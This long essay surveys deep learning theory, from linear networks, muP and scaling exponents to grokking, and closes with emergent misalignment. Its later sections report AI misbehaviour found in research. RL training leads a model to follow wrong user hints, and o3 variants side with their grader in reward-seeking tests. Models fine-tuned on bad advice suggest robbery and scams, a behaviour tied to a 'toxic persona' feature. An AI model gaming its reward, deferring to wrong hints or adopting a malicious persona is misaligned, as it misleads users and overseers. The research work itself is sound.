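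The results are much better when the data have more structure. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 features have a variance of 100 and the other 990 have a variance of 0.1. With 100 examples, κ is now about 1, and the fit recovers 99% of the true weights on the strong features and 9% of those on the weak ones. It passes through all 100 noisy answers, but this noise increases the error on new data by only about 22% of the noise variance. Even for someone who knew in advance which ten features mattered and used only those, the increase would be 11%. So a model can fit every training example, noise included, and lose little accuracy on new data, as long as the pattern depends on a few strong features and there are many weak ones to absorb the noise. If the pattern depended on the weak features, the model would miss most of it.

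This is the kind of explanation from principles that proponents of the theory-gap view want, because a researcher can calculate the error before fitting anything. It makes double descent and harmless overfitting much easier to understand. But the model is very different from a language model, as the Pehlevan Group acknowledges in the title of *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026). Ridge regression with a positive penalty has a single best solution, which any competent method will find, so the choice of update rule doesn't affect the result. In a deep network, the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

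The features in ridge regression are also fixed from the start. Deep networks change theirs during training, and Wilson considers this feature learning the main thing that sets them apart from other models. In one of his examples, a network predicts the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two people facing the same way can differ in almost every pixel, but the network can learn to represent them similarly and then predict angles far from those in its training data. With ridge regression, someone would have to supply that representation in advance.

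## How far existing theory predicts what training does

The theory of ridge regression predicts a model's error before training, but only for models with fixed features. Theorists have also solved a few networks whose features change during training, and found formulas for some aspects of training in realistic networks. How much theory is missing depends on how much these results let someone calculate before training.

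### A network with an exact solution

A neural network without its nonlinear rule only multiplies and adds, so however many layers it has, it computes nothing that a single layer could not. But it learns differently from a single layer, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how such a network learns when it has two layers.

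The smallest example has one weight in each layer, u and v. For an input of 1 the output is a = uv, and the correct output is s. If the loss is ½(s − a)², gradient descent pushes u up in proportion to v(s − a), and v up in proportion to u(s − a). Weights that start out equal stay equal, and if the steps are very small the output obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is time and τ (tau) is a constant that sets the speed of training. Progress is slow at first, because the push on each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. It speeds up as the weights grow, then slows again as a approaches s.

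Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a wide two-layer network splits into many independent copies of this equation, one for each component of the data. A component is a pattern of inputs that goes with a pattern of outputs, and s is the strength of the association. In a set of facts about living things, the difference between plants and animals would be a strong component, and the difference between two kinds of finch would be a weak one. A component that starts at a₀ reaches half its final value at

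t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Starting from 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ, and one of strength 1 does so at about 3.45τ. At 2τ the network has almost completely learned the strong component but only 5% of the weak one. The loss would drop sharply, plateau and then drop again, even though the same smooth equation governs training throughout. These steps come from the second layer, since with a single layer the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a and both components would get halfway at about 0.69τ.

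This result is useful for thinking about abilities that appear abruptly during training, because it shows that a step can be both sudden and predictable. It may also help explain generalisation, because random noise in the data tends to produce weak components, which the network learns last. After 6τ it has learned 99% of a component of strength 1 but only 5% of one of strength 0.2. A developer who stopped training at that point would keep the strong component and avoid most of the noise.

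The solution is exact for linear networks when the weights start small and already aligned with the components, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the learning rate is very low. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, as Simon and colleagues point out, but the resemblance is mostly qualitative. Using the formula also requires knowing the strength of each component. In a linear network, these strengths come directly from the correlations between inputs and outputs, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model's training text.

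### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to assume its layers are infinitely wide. Theorists can then describe the neurons collectively, as physicists describe a gas, without tracking each one. The result depends on the seemingly minor choice of how to scale the network's output.

Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from N neurons, multiplied by a constant that stops it from growing with N. At the start of training the contributions are random and partly cancel, so 1/√N is the natural choice. But training pushes all the contributions in a helpful direction together, so their changes don't cancel. With 1/√N, each contribution has to change by only 1/√N to change the output by 1, which is 0.001 in a network with a million neurons. With 1/N, each has to change by 1.

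Theorists call training "lazy" when the weights barely move, as happens with 1/√N. The network then behaves like linear regression with one fixed feature per parameter, namely the slope of the output with respect to that parameter at the start. The neural tangent kernel summarises these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step that corrects the answer to x also changes the answer to x′. From the kernel and the data, theorists can calculate the average error on new examples before training starts, and the calculation agrees closely with experiments on lazy networks. For ordinary networks, it often overestimates how many examples they need, because they learn features and lazy networks do not. The theory may apply to one stage of training large models, fine-tuning, in which a finished language model is trained further on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues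 cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy.

With 1/N, the features do change, and theorists call this kind of training "rich". Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network with 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons, so it learned the smaller network's structure. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and the network didn't learn that structure.

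Theorists also have equations for the rich limit, but they can solve them only for simple data, such as inputs where only a few directions matter. They cannot calculate which features a network will learn from text. An infinitely wide network can also fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so a theory must let the data grow with the model to explain how loss depends on the model's size.

All this work assumes that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They suggest it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that developers could not get any other way.

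### Learning rates for larger models

The best-known practical application of deep learning theory came from studying infinitely wide networks. Developers have to choose a learning rate, and the best one for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Trying many values on the large model would cost too much.

A rough argument gives the right correction to the learning rate, η, for most of the weights. Under the update rules that developers use for language models, each weight moves by about η at every step, however steep its slope. A neuron with N inputs therefore receives N small changes that tend to push its total the same way, so the total changes by an amount proportional to Nη. To keep that amount constant as N grows, η has to fall as 1/N. If 0.01 works best in layers 256 neurons wide, the rate for layers 8,192 wide should be 32 times lower, about 0.0003.

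Greg Yang and colleagues derived rules of this kind for every type of layer, which together make up the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The rules take the form η = η₀Nᶜ, where theory gives the exponent c and developers find η₀ by experimenting on a small model. In tests on language models of different widths, the best η₀ stayed nearly the same under μP, whereas the best learning rate under standard rules fell as the models got wider. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size.

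This prediction applies to models with billions of parameters, but it covers only the settings for a training run, not what the model will learn from its text. The theory also holds only in the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths developers use.

A related rule connects the learning rate to the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. In plain gradient descent on batches, two small steps end up close to one step of twice the size, so if a developer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps, the model follows nearly the same path. For the adaptive update rules commonly used to train language models, theory indicates that the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

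### The edge of stability

The learning rate η also limits how sharply curved a valley gradient descent can settle in. In the toy network with the loss (a + b − 3)², each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4η. At η = 0.1, the error shrinks to 60% of its previous size. At η = 0.6, the multiplier is −1.4, so each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last. The 4 is the greatest curvature of this loss, which researchers call its sharpness. In general, the overshoot grows with each step when the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

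In the toy network the sharpness never changes, but in deeper networks it tends to rise during training. One reason is that weights can multiply each other, as u and v do above, so the output becomes more sensitive to both as they grow. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained image networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness climbed to 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and then stayed at or just above it. The loss kept falling, though unevenly, whereas the usual theory implies that training should break down at that point.

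Later work explains why. Overshooting carries the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies away, and then the sharpness rises again. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillations and derived an equation for the resulting smooth path. In this equation, training behaves as if it included a penalty on curvature. The equation closely predicts the path of the parameters in realistic networks.

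Few results in the field are as precise. But the match is for training on all the data at once, and theorists have only partly extended it to the small batches and adaptive rules that developers use for language models. They also can't calculate how fast the sharpness of a realistic network will rise, and they haven't settled how much reducing sharpness improves performance on new data.

### Attempts to calculate a scaling exponent

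Developers can extrapolate scaling laws without knowing why they hold, but theorists have proposed several explanations. Two are the quantization model and an account based on superposition. A third derives the power law from the dimension of the data. If the examples lie on a surface with d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, so progress is slow when d is large. Since each of these mechanisms can produce a power law, observing one is weak evidence for any of them. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) even found power laws in networks trained on random walks through a graph, where the data have no explicit power law. A better test of a theory is whether it predicts the right exponent.

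Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for the amount of training data from two properties of text. Their argument has three steps:

1. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related. The strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). Random error in a correlation measured on P tokens falls as 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance n* proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
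2. The next token is easier to predict with more context. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context falls towards a floor roughly as n^(−γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*, its loss above the floor is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)) up to a constant.

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories that OpenAI models wrote, β is about 0.88 and γ about 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, a model should be able to use context 3.7 times as far back, and the part of its loss above the floor should fall by about 35%. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models of two standard designs from scratch, and their losses fell at close to the predicted rates. When they rescaled the loss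 curves for different context lengths using the same β and γ, the curves coincided, which is a more demanding test than matching a single slope.

None of the formula's constants is fitted to the curve it predicts, which is a clear advance on earlier work. However, the prediction does not come from the text alone. Cagnetta and colleagues could find β by counting pairs of tokens, but most long stretches of text occur only once, so they had to estimate γ by training language models and measuring how their loss depended on context. Quite different architectures gave nearly the same γ, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text.

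For WikiText the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.116 to 0.166, so ten times as much data would cut the loss above the floor by 23% to 32%. In these experiments n* was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use over 100,000. The theory covers only cases where data are the bottleneck, so the exponents for model size and compute need a separate explanation. It also assumes the power laws in text without explaining them, though they are easier to measure than the skills in the quantization model.

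The third step is an assumption about networks. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features, which would need far more data to use long contexts. Even a theory based on the statistics of text therefore depends on deep networks learning features quickly, and nobody has derived that they do so for language.

### Training by reinforcement

The theories so far concern training on a fixed set of correct answers. After this training, developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers, a program or another model gives each a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers want to know what other behavior will become more common along with those answers.

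Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer with an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. Let z be the score of an answer on some trait, such as 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short, and let ω (omega) be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, z)

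The covariance is the average of ωz minus the product of the two averages. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones are long but only 20% of the wrong ones, so 40% of all answers are long. If an update makes every correct answer 10% more likely and every wrong answer 10% less likely, the share of long answers rises to 42%, even though the reward did not depend on length. A second term is needed only if a given answer's score changes during training, which can happen for traits measured inside the network.

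Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariances over all the updates closely matched the measured change.

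The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation follows from the definitions of ω and an average, and so would hold for any training method. The researchers also needed the model's probabilities after each update to calculate ω, so they were accounting for a change that had already happened, whereas a forecast would require knowing ω before the update.

In simple cases, it is possible to predict which traits training will favour. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, with a hint that points to one of them. If the hints are right half the time, half of the model's correct answers agree with the hint, but only a sixth of its wrong ones do, so rewarding correct answers also favours agreement with the hint. If the hints are right a quarter of the time, the two shares are equal and the reward no longer favours agreement. This calculation gives the direction of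 the first update, but thousands of updates to a large model change the answers it tends to give and the correlations between their traits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, is a more ambitious attempt. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn a reward. The intuition is that if training covers ten environments equally, a habit that helps in only one gets a tenth of the reinforcement that a general strategy gets.

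*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it becomes dominant if training is varied enough. The variety needed follows a power law in how rare reward-seeking was initially.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking in which they teach a model that its grader and another authority want different things, then measure which one it sides with. In versions of OpenAI's o3, longer reinforcement learning made the model more likely to side with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the theory, since the variety of the training may have differed, but developers cannot yet assume the effect will occur.

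Reinforcement learning may also be simpler than the number of parameters suggests. A change to a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights normally takes a million numbers to describe, but a rank-1 change, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, takes only 2,000. Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the rank-1 part of the change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. In experiments on 13 language models, they also extrapolated the final change from an early stretch of training and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. Like a scaling law, this is a measured regularity that still needs an explanation.

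### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues regard solvable networks, infinite limits, scaling laws and rules for choosing settings as the beginnings of learning mechanics. They want it to start from the definition of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should describe the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, and make clear where it fails. Like much of physics, it would describe averages, aiming to predict the typical case accurately rather than to prove guarantees for the worst case, as classical learning theory tries to do.

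They also find reason for optimism in how similar different networks turn out to be. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and when researchers gave the same noise to generators with different architectures, the pictures were nearly identical. Large models trained on images and those trained on text also develop increasingly similar representations as they improve, although the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend only on what they have in common, so it may be short.

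The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviews the case for learning mechanics in *Quick paper review* and summarises how Simon and colleagues respond to sceptics. Some sceptics say that decades of theory have failed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning succeeded only recently and that the total effort has been small by the standards of other sciences. Others object that theory is far from explaining language models, and they reply that theories of parts of the problem can still help. A third objection is that high-level behaviour matters most and a low-level theory can't capture it. In response, they compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and tests of behaviour to psychology, each of which informs the next. They also expect theory to remain worthwhile as AI takes over more research, partly because people will need it to oversee the AI.

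Chan finds the last answer the weakest. More generally, he thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. He argues that most of the work explains phenomena experimenters had already found, and that people could have derived the main exception, μP, by experiment or from a simple toy model. Engineers he had spoken to did not find such theories useful for language models. He also thinks the programme lowers its ambition by leaving out the algorithms inside particular networks, and would fall short of the "scientific theory of deep learning" promised in the title.

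Three days later he published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought μP was one brilliant person's isolated achievement, but on rereading the literature he learned that Yang had built on several years of work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. μP was therefore part of a tradition that had accumulated results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. He kept his main doubt, and still considers it far from established that theory will explain why gradient descent generalises, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns.

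His original complaint about ambition is partly about what to call scientific. A theory that predicted every aggregate quantity would deserve the name, as thermodynamics does. But people who fear that a model has a dangerous ability need to know about that ability, whatever the theory is called.

### A missing theory of data

A commenter on Chan's review argues instead that the theory of the learning process is now quite sophisticated, so its failure to explain language models suggests that the unexplained part is in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to predict this from the tasks' loss functions alone.

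Chan objects that learning theory was also sophisticated in 2016, and it failed even more badly. The commenter uses the no-free-lunch theorem to show that generalisation must reflect the structure of the data. Chan replies that the theorem equally shows that generalisation must reflect the learner's inductive biases, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He also asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

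Experiments support both theories. Zhang and colleagues eliminated generalisation by changing only the labels, and Peleg and Hein reduced it by changing only the training method. Simon and colleagues see the two theories as complementary.

The solved examples suggest that the data are now the bigger obstacle. In the two-layer linear network, the equation is complete, and tasks differ only in their lists of strengths. Cagnetta and colleagues needed only two numbers about a text to predict how fast the loss falls. But both are averages over the whole text, so you can't tell from them whether it contained any Ruby code.

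### Whether any theory reaches an ability

Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is a convenient test of these theories because the ability is simple and appears only in large models. The table lists what each theory would have contributed to predicting this ability before training.

| Theory | Most realistic networks in which it works | Use for predicting addition |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | Linear networks | None, because carrying digits is not a linear operation |
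| Neural tangent kernel | Lazy networks, perhaps fine-tuning | An estimate of accuracy, if the features never changed |
| μP | Language models with billions of parameters | A good learning rate for the run |
| Edge of stability | Image networks trained on all the data at each step | None |
| Exponent from the statistics of text | Small language models on two collections of text | The trend in average loss, which addition barely affects |
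| Price equation | A language model with half a billion parameters | How fast correct sums spread in later reinforcement learning, if the model already produces some |

None of these theories predicts an ability of a billion-parameter model from its architecture, data and update rule. μP applies to models of that size, and the kernel calculation gives the right kind of prediction, but no theory does both. The Price equation comes closest to describing behaviour, but it covers only changes in how often a model does things it already does, and a trait that appears in none of the model's answers cannot spread.

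This supports the third premise of the theory-gap view, that no existing theory derives the success of training. It is weaker evidence that the gap will last, because AI systems have become very good at mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in November 2026. If theorists lacked only proofs, the gap could close within a few years.

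Proofs could fill some of the gaps in existing theory. For example, Madhow and Wang's bound holds for parameters drawn at random, and a proof could settle whether a similar bound holds for parameters found by gradient descent. But a proof needs a precise statement to start from, which mathematicians have for the Riemann hypothesis even though it remains unproved. Simon and colleagues list how to describe natural data and how to define a feature as open problems, and until someone solves them there is no precise statement about language to prove. AI systems can propose definitions as well, but finding out which ones are useful would take experiments on real networks.

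A proof may also be too long to explain why its result is true. The first computer-checked version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If a theorem about training had a proof as long as that first version, developers could use the theorem to make reliable forecasts but would still be unable to say why training works.

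## Two surprises explained afterwards: grokking and emergent misalignment

Theorists cannot yet predict the abilities of a large model, but researchers have explained some surprises afterwards. These explanations offer a way to check whether the obstacle was the models' complexity or the lack of an adequate theory of training. If complexity was the only obstacle, examining the models' internal workings should have fully explained the surprises, whereas if the theory was missing, it should have left part of them unexplained. Two well-studied cases are grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general.

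### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the usual architecture of language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about which numbers were neighbours.

In one run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it still showed little sign of being able to do the other half, but by about a million steps it got almost all of that half right too. A developer who had stopped once the network got the training examples right would have concluded that it could only memorise.

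The delay was longer when there was less training data. In a task about rearranging five objects, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data made the median wait 40–50% longer, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. For one complicated formula, the networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other changes to the training.

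Power and colleagues did not explain how the networks solved the tasks, but they did publish a clue. The output weights of a network trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle.

### Adding on a circle

The explanation came from Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and three others. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and they trained it on 30% of them. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They then worked out its algorithm, which a smaller sum can illustrate. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 makes 2, and the network's method would go as follows:

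1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 at equal distances around a circle, 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The result is the cosine and sine of 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, where the number 2 sits.
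3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer scores 1 and all the others score less.
4. Repeat this on other circles where neighbouring numbers are two steps apart, or three, and add up the scores.

The number of steps between neighbours is the circle's frequency. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
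|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

On each circle, some wrong answer scores fairly close to the right one, but it is a different wrong answer each time, so the right answer has clearly the highest total. Adding scores across circles matters much more with 113 numbers, because the best wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

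The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple single-frequency formula closely matched the activations, and replacing all 433 with their formulas did not change the accuracy.

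### Gradual change before a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. From these measurements, they identified three phases of training.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circular algorithm for the training data, although test performance hardly changed. The network had therefore already built the general method when test accuracy jumped in the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

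However, nobody could have used these measures to forecast the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

A later account, by Varma and colleagues, did lead to new predictions. It treats grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever produces confident answers with smaller weights. Suppose memorising needs one unit of squared weight per example, while the general circuit needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Weight decay then favours the general circuit with 4,000 examples, but memorising with 500. A network that has already generalised should therefore go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough set, an effect called ungrokking. Near the number of examples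 where both circuits need the same squared weight, the network should reach only partial accuracy on new examples, which is called semi-grokking. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both predictions.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained needed it, or some other technique that discourages overfitting, but Power and colleagues got their million-step example without it. The size of the starting weights also matters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) changed it in *Omnigrok* to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Grokking doesn't require a neural network either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and suggests it could occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

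### Why training finds the circles

Knowing that circles work doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them, since a network can fit every sum in other ways. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the circles from the single principle that training favours a large margin. The margin is the right answer's smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer on any example, for weights of a fixed total size.

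The scores for 5 + 4 illustrate why using several frequencies gives a larger margin. One frequency at full strength gives the right answer a lead of 0.38, while dividing the same strength equally among three frequencies gives it a lead of 1.17. Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, a squaring rule in place of the usual nonlinear rule, and enough neurons. They proved that in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. Solutions without this structure can fit all the data, but their margins are smaller.

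The theorem explains the circles well, but it has gaps as an explanation of grokking. It assumes that the network trains on every pair, so there are no new sums to generalise to. It also describes the best solution, not how gradient descent reaches it. And it predicts neurons for all 56 frequencies in addition modulo 113, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five.

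*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training proceeds in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first, all the neurons have a negligible effect on the output. Each neuron's weights slowly turn towards the pattern that would best reduce the remaining error. Eventually some neurons' weights grow large enough to affect the output noticeably, the loss drops, and the process repeats with the error that is left.

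For modular addition, this theory predicts the order in which the network learns frequencies, the size of each drop in loss and a minimum waiting time. Kunin and colleagues tested it on addition modulo 20, with inputs built from three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted drops are proportional to the squares of the strengths, so the strongest wave should account for 76% of the initial loss, the next for 19% and the weakest for 5%. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and the theory closely approximated the whole course of training.

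In the usual set-up, where each number is a separate symbol, all frequencies are equally strong, so this ranking can't determine which ones a network will use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved that the frequencies then compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights becomes dominant. Theory can therefore explain why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but you have to look at the random starting values to know which one.

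These analyses all used waves because earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derived the waves from the training data. If the first number is 3, the answer is the second number moved three places around the clock. Waves are the natural way to describe such shifts because a shifted wave keeps its frequency. While the weights are small, the training equations therefore split into a separate set for each frequency. In a test with addition modulo 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those.

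Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a different operation, XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. They predicted from the statistics of the data that the neurons would form patterns with only two values, +1 and −1, instead of smooth waves. When they trained a network on XOR for numbers up to 63, patterns of this type appeared.

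This prediction derives the internal features from the data without examining a trained network, and predictions of this kind are missing for large models. Morwani and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a class of operations that appears to include XOR, so the prediction was less risky than it may seem. The derivation is also reliable only while the weights are small.

When they gave 10% of the training sums random answers, the outcome depended heavily on weight decay. Without it, the network memorised everything, including the wrong answers, and got no new sums right. With a moderate amount, it got new sums right and ignored the wrong answers. With twice that amount, it failed to learn at all.

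### Different algorithms for the same task

Similar networks can learn to add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while those with attention fixed at a constant value used another, the Pizza.

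The Pizza algorithm also puts numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs are on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer from the line a midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

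The difference between the algorithms is easy to miss. When the researchers isolated one circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the output scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock formula might have accepted it. Changing the network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other.

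Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original Pizza account didn't explain how the MLP layer computes its output. Zhong and colleagues had only confirmed what the layer does by trying every input.

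The training rule can also change how a network carries out the same algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31. Standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in that layer, the figure rose to about 254, although the algorithm stayed the same. The more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the others performed better when the researchers deleted neurons. A theory that predicts the algorithm but not how it is spread across neurons would not account for these differences.

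### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that nobody had trained the model to behave this way. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers discovered it by accident.

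In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

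Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment and no set of correct answers did, so neither the subject of the training nor fine-tuning itself can be responsible alone. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Safety training made no meaningful difference in these experiments, since a version of GPT-4o without it was affected about as much.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require a very large model or a large change to its weights. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Even a rank-1 change to a single table of weights could produce the effect.

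These percentages depend on the scoring, much as sudden jumps in ability do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparing models trained on wrong answers with models trained on correct ones therefore gives better evidence than any single rate.

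### A persona inside the model

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared feature activations in the original and misaligned models and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then strengthened each of these features in the original model to see which made its answers misaligned.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in this feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

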